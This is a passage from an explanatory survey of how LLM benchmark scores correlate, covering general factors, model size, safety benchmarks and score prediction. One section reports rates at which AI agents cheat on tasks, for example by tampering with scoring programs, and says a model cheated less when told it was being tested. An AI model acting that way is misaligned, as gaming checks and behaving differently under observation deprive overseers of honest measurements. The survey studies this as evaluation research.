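Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that could not have leaked, to see whether scores on it still follow general capability. They should in the deep world, but only weakly in the contingent world, because nobody would have paid to develop the ability it tests.

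Outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models score poorly on them. A collection of famous new benchmarks could therefore make models look less general than they are.

Burnham's best evidence for the contingent world is indirect. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models excelled at that without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. The small "Claudiness" component in Epoch AI's data reflects this pattern, which Burnham calls weak evidence. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if improvement in one area carried over to all the others, but they might do it anyway.

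In the contingent world, models could still improve across the board. Burnham sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train for. But developers would have to pay for each improvement, so broad progress would last only as long as the investment did.

### What model size explains

Size is the easiest possible cause to test, because developers of open models usually publish it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Ryan Kearns argues that factor analysis as psychologists use it leaves out an important property of language models, their number of parameters. This known design figure predicts a model's scores on most tests, and people have no equivalent. An analysis that ignores it may find a "capability" that largely reflects model size.

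Earlier studies had found signs of this. Burnell and colleagues, in their 2023 analysis, found a correlation of 0.70 between the comprehension factor and the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac found that size explained 25% of the variation in their general factor.

Across 4,395 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, Kearns found an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 BBH subtasks. Kearns then fitted a curve for each subtask that predicted a model's score from its size, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48. If scores are jointly normal, two subtasks with the average correlation rank about 73% of model pairs the same way before adjusting for size and 67% after. Unrelated subtasks would agree on 50% of pairs, so size accounts for roughly a quarter of the agreement beyond chance.

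Size mattered much more for some subtasks than for others. It explained 52% of the variation in scores on Ruin names, which asks for the funniest alteration of a film or band name, but only 12% on Web of lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

Kearns also claims that model size underlies the dominant factor in ordinary factor analysis, but the evidence for this is weaker. A standard analysis of the 19 subtasks produced one factor with 72% of the shared variation, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then both added size to the analysis and allowed scores to flatten near the top and bottom of the scale. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

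However, the second change alone gave almost the same result: 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split because of the new scale, and adding size made little difference to the split. Adding size did improve the balance of fit and simplicity on two standard criteria.

Size alone is also a poor predictor. Kearns held out one subtask at a time, fitted each predictor to the lower four-fifths of its scores and predicted the top fifth. The mean squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components of the other subtasks and 1.16 using Kearns's factors. The last two errors don't differ significantly, but both are far lower than the first. Models must therefore differ in ways that affect many subtasks and can't be predicted from size alone.

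Some of the remaining correlation could come from differences in training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Two models with the same number of parameters can learn from very different amounts of text.

### A general factor on the leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues studied the same leaderboard using answers from more than 4,000 models to individual questions on all six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures by fitting each one to hundreds of random samples of questions, because there were too many questions to analyse together.

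| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

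RMSEA measures how far the correlations a structure implies are from the observed ones, so lower is better. AUC measures how well the structure separates right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Hardy and colleagues preferred the fifth structure, which psychologists call a bifactor model. The sixth matched the correlations slightly better but predicted held-out answers much worse, a sign that it had fitted noise. The first predicted answers just as well as the bifactor model, but it assumes that benchmarks are unrelated and so can't explain why they correlate. In the bifactor model, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

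$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_j g_i + c_j s_{ik} - d_j)}}$$

where $g_i$ is the model's general factor, $s_{ik}$ is its factor for benchmark *k*, which contains the question, and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty. The weights $a_j$ and $c_j$ show how much the answer depends on each factor.

The bifactor model was the best of the six models on balance, but it doesn't fit well by every standard. It scored about 0.84 on the comparative fit index, which compares a structure with one where no questions are related, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark, the score fell only to about 0.80, so the division into six benchmarks explains little of what the general factor doesn't. They also warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in data about people, and nobody knows whether the same happens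 with language models.

The general factor is closely tied to model size. It rises by 1.05 units on the ability scale for every tenfold increase in parameters, after allowing for how people tuned the models and who submitted them. The MMLU-Pro factor rises by 0.52 units, and the other five benchmark factors change by between −0.08 and 0.13. Most of the benefit of size is therefore common to all six benchmarks, though larger models gain something extra on MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of knowledge.

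Hardy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.97 for the general factor's slope, calculated as

$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the slope and $\tau$ is how much it varies between the random samples of questions. At 0.97, $\tau$ is only about 0.18, so the link with size barely depends on which questions are in the sample. The figure describes the slope alone. It doesn't mean that the general factor ranks models with a reliability of 0.97, or that size accounts for 97% of it.

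In a separate analysis of the models' benchmark scores, about 40% of the total variation was linked to size, including cases where size helped more on one benchmark, or in one family of models, than in another. Once Hardy and colleagues set aside differences in benchmark difficulty, the average effect of size accounted for only 26% of the variation. This lower figure better indicates how much size raises all scores together.

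A model's submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation, compared with 4% for its architecture and 2% for its tuning and setup. The 9% covers effects that extend across all six benchmarks, and submitters' effects on particular benchmarks accounted for another 4%. The submitter category is mainly the account that uploaded the model, but it also includes whether the model or its base was later removed.

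Some submitters' models are thus better than others on everything, as one would expect if some developers have better data, more compute or more thorough preparation for tests. Leaked questions could have the same effect. The submitter's share fell to 3% in the analysis of underlying abilities, after adjusting for size and tuning. Hardy and colleagues warn against treating any of these associations as causal, partly because the information about the models came from submitters and may contain errors.

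When models were ranked by the corrected general factor, only one of the roughly 43 models in the original top 1% stayed there, but about 90% of the top tenth remained in the top tenth. Across the whole leaderboard, the two rankings agreed on 83% of model pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.66).

The original leaders may still be good models despite the large changes in rank. Scores at the top are close together, so a small correction can move a model many places. A model can also raise its leaderboard average by doing especially well on one benchmark, such as IFEval, but the general factor leaves out that strength.

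### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) studied the effect of preparation by giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. This extra training should have reduced any advantage some models had because their developers had trained them on similar tasks.

Zhang and colleagues used 61 models from six families, including Llama, Qwen and GPT-2, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, general question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, and each had at least 1,000 training examples. The researchers trained each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tested them on questions outside the training set.

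| Kendall's tau | Models as released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 276 benchmark pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |

On average, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. An extreme case was Qwen1.5-14B on NQ-Open, where models answer factual questions in their own words. As released, it ranked about 50th of the 61 models, behind one with only 410 million parameters. After training, it ranked 14th.

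The earlier range-restriction example treated each score as a shared ability plus a part specific to the benchmark. If that model holds and scores are jointly normal, the rise in tau implies that the variance of the specific part fell from about 37% of the shared variance to about 8%. Unequal preparation therefore caused much of the disagreement among these benchmarks, including disagreement that might have looked like a difference between abilities.

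Equal preparation strengthened the agreement between benchmarks, which counts against one version of the contingent explanation. If benchmarks had agreed mainly because some developers prepared their models for all of them and others for none, equal preparation should have weakened the agreement. The first principal component's share of the variation also rose, from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone.

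Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extra training had created the agreement by making the models more alike. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen because all of them came out earlier. Among base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking before the extra training had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it. So the order was already present in how well the models predicted ordinary text, and leaked test questions can't easily explain that because the documents were new. Among models already trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51.

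The experiment doesn't show that one general ability explains the correlation between benchmarks. The first component after training rises with pre-training compute, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. More compute could strengthen one general ability, or it could teach a model more about thousands of separate things.

### Models as released

People who use a model without further training rely on the preparation its developer gave it. If the model does badly on their kind of task because it has seen few examples, it is a worse choice for them, even if further training could make it good. For these users the relevant average is 0.52, not 0.76. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend their method as an addition to ordinary testing, mainly for people who plan to adapt a model.

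The 0.76 may also be too high for benchmarks in general. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks where training gave odd results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models, which left the ones where the method worked best. Only two of the 24 required models to write out an answer, and none was agentic.

The method is hard to apply to other benchmarks because many no longer come with training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the examples with reinforcement learning at test time, in which a model learns from rewards. This also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together. A harder problem is that some companies don't readily let outsiders fine-tune their models, so nobody else can check how much of those models' lead comes from preparation.

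## Which benchmarks tell us something the others do not?

A benchmark may correlate weakly with all the others because it measures an ability they miss, because it is noisy, or because it is so easy or so hard that the models' scores barely differ. Only the first of these is a reason to run it.

### Telling a new signal from noise

The quickest check is to look at how spread out a test's scores are. If ten models score between 96% and 99% on a test of 200 questions, luck alone moves each score by about 1.1 points, roughly as much as the models differ. The test is saturated, and its ranking of those models will disagree with almost any other test's ranking. A test on which every model scores near zero has the same problem.

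If the scores are well spread, the next step is to run the same models again. If the second ranking differs a lot from the first, chance has a large effect on the answers. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* recommends also varying the prompts and the rules for extracting answers between runs, because these can change scores too.

Comparing results on random halves of a benchmark can show that it has too few questions, which repeated runs can't. The halves may also give different results because the benchmark mixes several abilities.

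| Result of the checks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Scores bunched near the top or bottom | The benchmark is too easy or too hard for these models |
| Scores spread out, but repeated runs disagree | Chance or the test settings affect the answers |
| Repeated runs agree, but halves disagree | There are too few questions, or they test different things |
| Repeated runs and halves both agree | The benchmark measures something the others don't |

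Even in the last case, the "something" may not be an ability. It could be an unusual answer format that some models handle badly.

Existing correlations can sometimes show, without any new runs, that a benchmark is not just noisy. If the errors on two benchmarks are unrelated, their correlation can't exceed the square root of either one's reliability, so a benchmark's reliability is at least the square of its highest correlation with any other. IFEval, which tests instruction following, correlates weakly with the rest of the Open LLM Leaderboard, but *Benchmark^2* reports a Kendall's tau of 0.80 between IFEval and EQ-Bench. For jointly normal scores, that is a Pearson correlation of about 0.95, which implies a reliability of at least 0.90 among the models in that comparison, so IFEval is probably not just noisy.

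MuSR, the leaderboard's test of deduction from long stories, correlates weakly with other benchmarks, but this doesn't show that it measures one distinct ability. Sha and Zhao calculated effective dimensionality, an estimate of the number of independent directions in the scores, for the parts of several benchmarks across 188 models. The seven parts of MATH had a value of 1.3, which means they rank models in much the same way. MuSR's three parts had a value of 2.4, close to the maximum of 3, so they may test three different skills or their scores may contain a lot of noise.

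### Removing one benchmark at a time

Sha and Zhao also tested how much each of the leaderboard's six benchmarks contributes by removing one at a time and recalculating effective dimensionality, which was 1.66 with all six. Removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark, while removing MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02.

Removing IFEval changed the overall ranking of the 4,576 models more than removing MMLU-Pro did. Without MMLU-Pro, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the original, so about 97% of model pairs kept their order. Without IFEval, tau was 0.83, and about 92% of pairs kept their order. Sha and Zhao conclude that IFEval is the only irreplaceable benchmark of the six.

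MMLU-Pro is easy to replace because BBH ranks models almost identically. That doesn't make MMLU-Pro a poor benchmark. BBH would be just as easy to replace if MMLU-Pro stayed. The test only measures the effect of removing one benchmark while keeping the other five, so it doesn't justify removing both.

The removal test can also make a noisy benchmark look irreplaceable. If removing IFEval lowers effective dimensionality by 0.30, the other five benchmarks have an effective dimensionality of about 1.36. Adding a column of random numbers to those five would raise it by 0.50, to about 1.86, so the random numbers would look more irreplaceable than IFEval. The test is therefore useful only for benchmarks already known to be reliable.

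### Safety benchmarks and capability

Safety benchmarks are supposed to measure something other than general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

The paper first gave 26 chat models a capability score. To calculate it, the paper standardised each model's results on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, and took the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. The paper then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher result always meant a safer model.

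For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
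| BBQ, answer given in the text | Social bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, answer not given | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

QuALITY and GPQA are in the table because researchers use them to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Both turned out to be ordinary capability benchmarks.

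The tests that tracked capability mostly measured what a model knows or can work out, while the others mostly measured how it tends to behave. Recognising that an act is wrong, for example, takes knowledge, and more capable models have more of it. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability. Someone developing a new safety test should therefore measure its correlation with capability.

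The choice of scoring method can matter as much as the choice of questions. Ren and colleagues used MMLU to measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. One common measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that rewards accurate models, so comparing models on it is nearly the same as comparing their accuracy.

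For someone choosing benchmarks, a strong negative correlation with capability differs from a low one because it still makes the result fairly predictable. Ren and colleagues count sycophancy among the tests that don't measure capability, which is right for their purpose, because a developer can't improve the score just by building a stronger model. But the correlation is −0.67, so if scores are jointly normal, the more capable of two models would be the more sycophantic about 74% of the time. Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs were much less predictable from capability, though they would have to pass the checks for noise before anyone could call them informative. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

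The correlations are now mainly of historical interest. The models tested included Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, and developers have since changed how they train models to behave. Stronger models may now do better than weaker ones on a test where they did worse in 2024.

### Can a safety test track capability and still matter?

One objection is that people need safe models whether or not safety improves with capability. Ren and colleagues discuss a version of this objection for alignment, which is how well a model follows its operators' goals. In unfamiliar situations, a model's skills may carry over while its intended goals do not, so alignment would still matter even if scores on current alignment tests correlate with capability.

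They reply that if such failures persist as models become more capable, benchmarks whose scores rise with capability don't measure them. If greater capability removes the failures, it is unclear why they need separate safety research. Either way, a better score on such a benchmark doesn't show that anyone has made models safer than ordinary development would have.

This is a good answer about where to direct research, but it doesn't settle which model is safe enough to use. Correlation ignores the level of the scores, and safety often depends on that level. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of attempts to get help with biological weapons. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A company deploying either model would want to know that figure even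 if capability perfectly predicted how models rank on the test.

### Do stronger models cheat less?

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The tracker has results for 20 models. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) lists some of the rates missing from the tracker's front page.

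| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stronger models may cheat less, or these two developers may have done more to discourage cheating. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed-weight models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse still. Models differ far more on this benchmark than leading models do on most capability tests, so it probably adds information that a capability score lacks. It separates the two GPT-6.2 models poorly because both scores are close to zero.

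An earlier study supports the explanation based on training. *AISI's Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of the capability evaluations run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, so the results do not clearly show that the later ones cheated less. The institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model and not only on its capability.

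Results from different tests of cheating don't always agree. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. The two models had the same rate on Gray Swan's test.

Models may seem honest partly because they recognise that they are being tested. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If stronger models are generally better at spotting tests, safety scores could rise with capability even where behaviour in real use doesn't improve.

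### Benchmarks and human preference

People's opinions of a model's answers may also provide information that benchmarks lack. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compares benchmark scores with an unusually large set of human ratings. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared answers from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, in over 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. The researchers correlated the ratings in 55 overlapping categories with scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

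Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most kinds of human rating. Ratings of safety, and of how models handled attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Ratings of help with language and of open question answering were largely uncorrelated with the benchmarks.

However, all these correlations come from four models. Two unrelated rankings of four models are identical one time in 24, so chance would produce about 370 perfect matches among the 8,800 pairings of a benchmark with a rating category. The models were all versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, so any two scores that rise steadily with size will correlate.

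Schaeffer and colleagues found that three dimensions account for the whole table of correlations, and they interpret the largest as general ability. The small sample also explains why three are enough, because the scores of four models can vary around their average in only three independent directions, whatever the benchmarks measure. They also had some success predicting each model's human ratings from the other three models, but they caution against reading too much into this because of the sample size.

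The negative correlations for safety resemble what Ren and colleagues found for sycophancy using more models. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor. Data from four models of one family isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Tests built to match Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena needs thousands of votes from users to rank a new model, so researchers have built cheaper tests meant to reproduce its ranking. Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts that people sent to Chatbot Arena and has a language model judge the answers. MixEval uses existing benchmark questions that resemble what people ask on the web.

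*Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind developed at Google. It combines mostly multiple-choice questions on facts, problem-solving and social bias into one score, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.77 for MMLU.

The advantage over MMLU is less certain than it looks because both correlations come from few models. The paper gives the number of models as 13 in some places and 14 in others, but its *p*-values imply about nine models for the 0.92 and about 12 for the 0.77. The usual 95% intervals would then overlap, at roughly 0.66 to 0.98 and 0.35 to 0.93.

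The evidence that the test works is also circular. Spangher and colleagues tried several ways of combining the scores, kept the one that correlated best with Chatbot Arena, and reported that correlation as evidence. The highest correlation is partly due to luck, which won't carry over to other models. A fairer check would fix the method first and then measure how well it ranks models released later.

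If a test's ranking matches Chatbot Arena's even for new models, that shows the test is a good substitute for the Arena, but not that voters reward the right things. If voters prefer confident answers to correct ones, a test designed to agree with them will favour the same models. The closer the match, the less the test adds for someone who already has the Arena ranking. The test is useful because it is cheap to run and can rank a model before the public has voted on it.

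### Robotics and embodied tasks

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, published in August 2026, looks for unique information in a whole set of benchmarks at once. It covers 51 models and 12 tests of the visual and spatial understanding that a robot needs, such as judging distances or pointing to free space on a table. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of tests is 0.49.

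The audit predicts each benchmark's scores from the other 11, leaving out the model whose score it is predicting. A benchmark is more redundant when the prediction explains more of the variation in its scores. The prediction explains 73% for Where2Place (pointing), but only 38% for BLINK (visual perception across several images), 35% for RoboSpatial (spatial understanding from a robot's point of view) and 32% for RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes).

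According to the audit, a benchmark may be hard to predict only because it is noisy. The audit's figures can rule out one kind of noise, luck on individual questions. The number of questions and the spread of the scores are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from this luck.

| Benchmark | Questions | Variation due to luck on questions | Variation predicted from the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
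| Where2Place | 100 | 6% | 73% |
| BLINK | 3,807 | Under 1% | 38% |
| RoboSpatial | 350 | 8% | 35% |
| RealWorldQA | 765 | 4% | 32% |

A shortage of questions therefore can't explain why the last three benchmarks look unique, but differences in how people ran the tests still could. Of the 564 scores in the table, 405 come from published reports, and 25 of those are medians of conflicting published values. Only repeated runs under the same conditions would show whether those differences are the cause.

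Much of what the 12 benchmarks share is general capability rather than anything specific to robots. Their first principal component correlates at 0.95 with that of nine general tests, including MMLU-Pro and a test of reading documents. In the audit, removing the part of each benchmark's scores that general capability predicted reduced the average size of the correlations between benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.25, though the correlations for a few pairs barely changed.

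| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation | After removing general capability |
|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ERQA and MindCube | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.00 | −0.36 |

Independent noise in two benchmarks would not produce the strong correlations that remain in the first three rows. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench are nearly redundant, but their correlation shows that both measure something beyond general capability. That may be skill at pointing, or just the ability to answer in image coordinates, which only these two tests require. No other benchmark correlates with BLINK in this way, so its uniqueness is harder to confirm.

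The audit also builds a smaller set of benchmarks by adding one at a time. At each step it chooses the benchmark with the highest value of

$$U = g\,(1 - R^2)$$

where *g* measures how widely the benchmark spreads the models and $R^2$ is the share of its variation that the benchmarks already chosen can explain. The first four choices are RefSpatial-Bench, MindCube (building a picture of a scene from a few views), VSI-Bench (space in videos) and BLINK. Together they have 78.5% of the total *U* of all 12. Where2Place comes only fifth, because RefSpatial-Bench already covers most of what it measures.

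This formula can also count noise as information, since noise spreads scores out and makes them harder to explain. *g* favours hard tests because it is a Gini coefficient, which measures spread relative to the average score. Scores vary slightly more in percentage points on Where2Place than on RefSpatial-Bench, but Where2Place has a lower *g* because its average score is higher.

MindCube is among the three best predictors for seven of the other 11 benchmarks, so its score helps predict results on tests that an evaluator leaves out. BLINK is a poor predictor of the others but may measure something they don't. An evaluator who could run only one of the two would learn more about the whole set from MindCube, even though it is more redundant.

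## Can a benchmark score be predicted without running the benchmark?

When benchmarks rank models similarly, we can estimate a model's missing scores from its known ones. BenchPress, the predictor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built on their table of published scores, has a typical error of about 4.6 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a middling one, but often not to choose between models with close scores. Tests by other researchers have had less encouraging results.

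### Earlier predictors

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used past results on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, to predict a model's result on a task from the model's family, its number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. They also looked for a "small-bench", a few tasks that would best predict results on the full collection. One such set was as informative about new model families as BIG-bench Hard (BBH) and a third of its size.

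A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers usually find one by training many models of different sizes, but Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 existing public models. They described each model by a few capability numbers calculated from standard benchmarks, and assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities. From these numbers they could accurately predict how GPT-4 would do on agentic tasks.

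Their method needs a nearly complete table. Under 5% of the benchmark scores are missing from the data they released, whereas more than three-quarters of the cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried this older method on the eight benchmarks with the most scores in their table. Its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. They still consider the older method better for predicting the scores of a model that is stronger than every model in the table.

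### How BenchPress works

BenchPress first converts each percentage score *s* to a logit, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

$$\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{100-s}$$

Logits help because the same increase in difficulty lowers some models' scores by more points than others'. Suppose benchmark B is 1.5 logits harder than benchmark A.

| Score on A | Logit | Logit minus 1.5 | Predicted score on B |
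|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | −2.89 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.00 | −1.50 | 18% |
| 80% | 1.39 | −0.11 | 47% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 98% | 3.89 | 2.39 | 92% |

The model at 80% loses 33 points, while the one at 98% loses only 6. Subtracting 33 points from every model's score would give the weakest model −13%. In a preliminary comparison of methods, using logits instead of raw scores reduced the median error from 5.95 points to 5.2, a useful but modest gain.

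The second step standardises each benchmark's logits, using the models with known scores. A model's standardised score *z* is the number of standard deviations its logit is above or below the average for those models. A few benchmarks, such as the Codeforces rating for competitive programming, don't use percentages, and BenchPress standardises their scores without taking logits.

The third step predicts the standardised score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

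$$\hat{z}_{mb} = \bar{z} + (\bar{z}_m - \bar{z}) + (\bar{z}_b - \bar{z}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of all the known scores, $\bar{z}_m$ is the model's average and $\bar{z}_b$ is the benchmark's. Standardising has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so only the model's average and the last two terms matter. The model's average is its general standing. The last two terms are a correction for how this model differs from others on this kind of benchmark, and they use two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, because two components had worked best on the table.

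The correction also addresses a bias in the averages. If only leading models have scores on a hard new benchmark, a leading model would look average on it, and a model scored mostly on such benchmarks would seem weaker than it is.

BenchPress finds the *u*'s and *v*'s by minimising the squared errors on the known scores plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squares of all these numbers. The penalty keeps the correction small where there is little evidence for it. BenchPress solves for the models' numbers with the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. It does this from ten random starting points and averages the results.

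The last step reverses the first two. Suppose a benchmark has an average logit of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A model has a general standing of 0.8 and a correction of 0.1 on this benchmark, so its predicted *z* is 0.9. Multiplying by 1.2 gives a logit of 1.08, which is a score of about 75%. Without the correction, the predicted score would be 72%.

### How close the predictions come

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, predicted them from the rest of the table and repeated this with different random selections. They compared 84 combinations of prediction method and score transformation. Some regression methods were about as accurate as BenchPress, but they made no prediction for roughly a fifth of the hidden scores.

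| Method | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average | 10.0 |
| The benchmark's average, adjusted for the model's general standing | 8.2 |
| The model's scores on the most closely correlated benchmarks | 6.3 |
| Two components without separate offsets | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5, names hidden | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, names shown | 3.5 |

BenchPress roughly halves the error of guessing the average. It beats the other two-component methods by only half a point, so the choice of formula matters less than using the correlations at all.

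The two GPT-5.5 results come from a test of whether a language model can also predict the hidden scores. For each one, the prompt listed the target model's known scores and the results of the five most similar models that had taken the benchmark. With the names of models and benchmarks removed, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress. With the names, it was more than a point better. The improvement may come from knowledge of what the benchmarks test or from memorized published results, and the experiment can't separate the two. Only the first would help with a model released after GPT-5.5's training. GPT-5.5 was also told to give a quick estimate without calculations, so a more careful attempt might do better. BenchPress fills in the whole table at once, without a paid query for each score.

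Many users care more about which of two models is better than about exact scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the hidden scores on each benchmark with predictions, then checked the order of every pair of models with at least one hidden score. The predicted order was right for 83.8% of all these pairs, 88.0% of those whose true scores were at least two points apart, and 92.1% of those at least five points apart.

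The results were worse at the top of the rankings. On the median benchmark, the predicted top tenth contained only 72% of the models that belonged there, so a shortlist based on predictions would miss more than a quarter of the best models.

### Five benchmarks in place of the rest

A probe set is a small group of benchmarks run to predict scores on the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built theirs one benchmark at a time, each time adding the one that most reduced the prediction error over the whole table. They did this once with all 133 benchmarks as candidates and once with 25 that are cheap to run.

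| Candidates | First five benchmarks chosen | Median error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | GPQA Diamond, HLE, Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
| Cheap ones only | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles, and Aider Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. Most of the others test reasoning, mathematics or knowledge.

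The 3.93 error is lower than it should be, partly because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they used to measure the error. Their choice therefore fits some chance patterns in this table. They acknowledge this and advise repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

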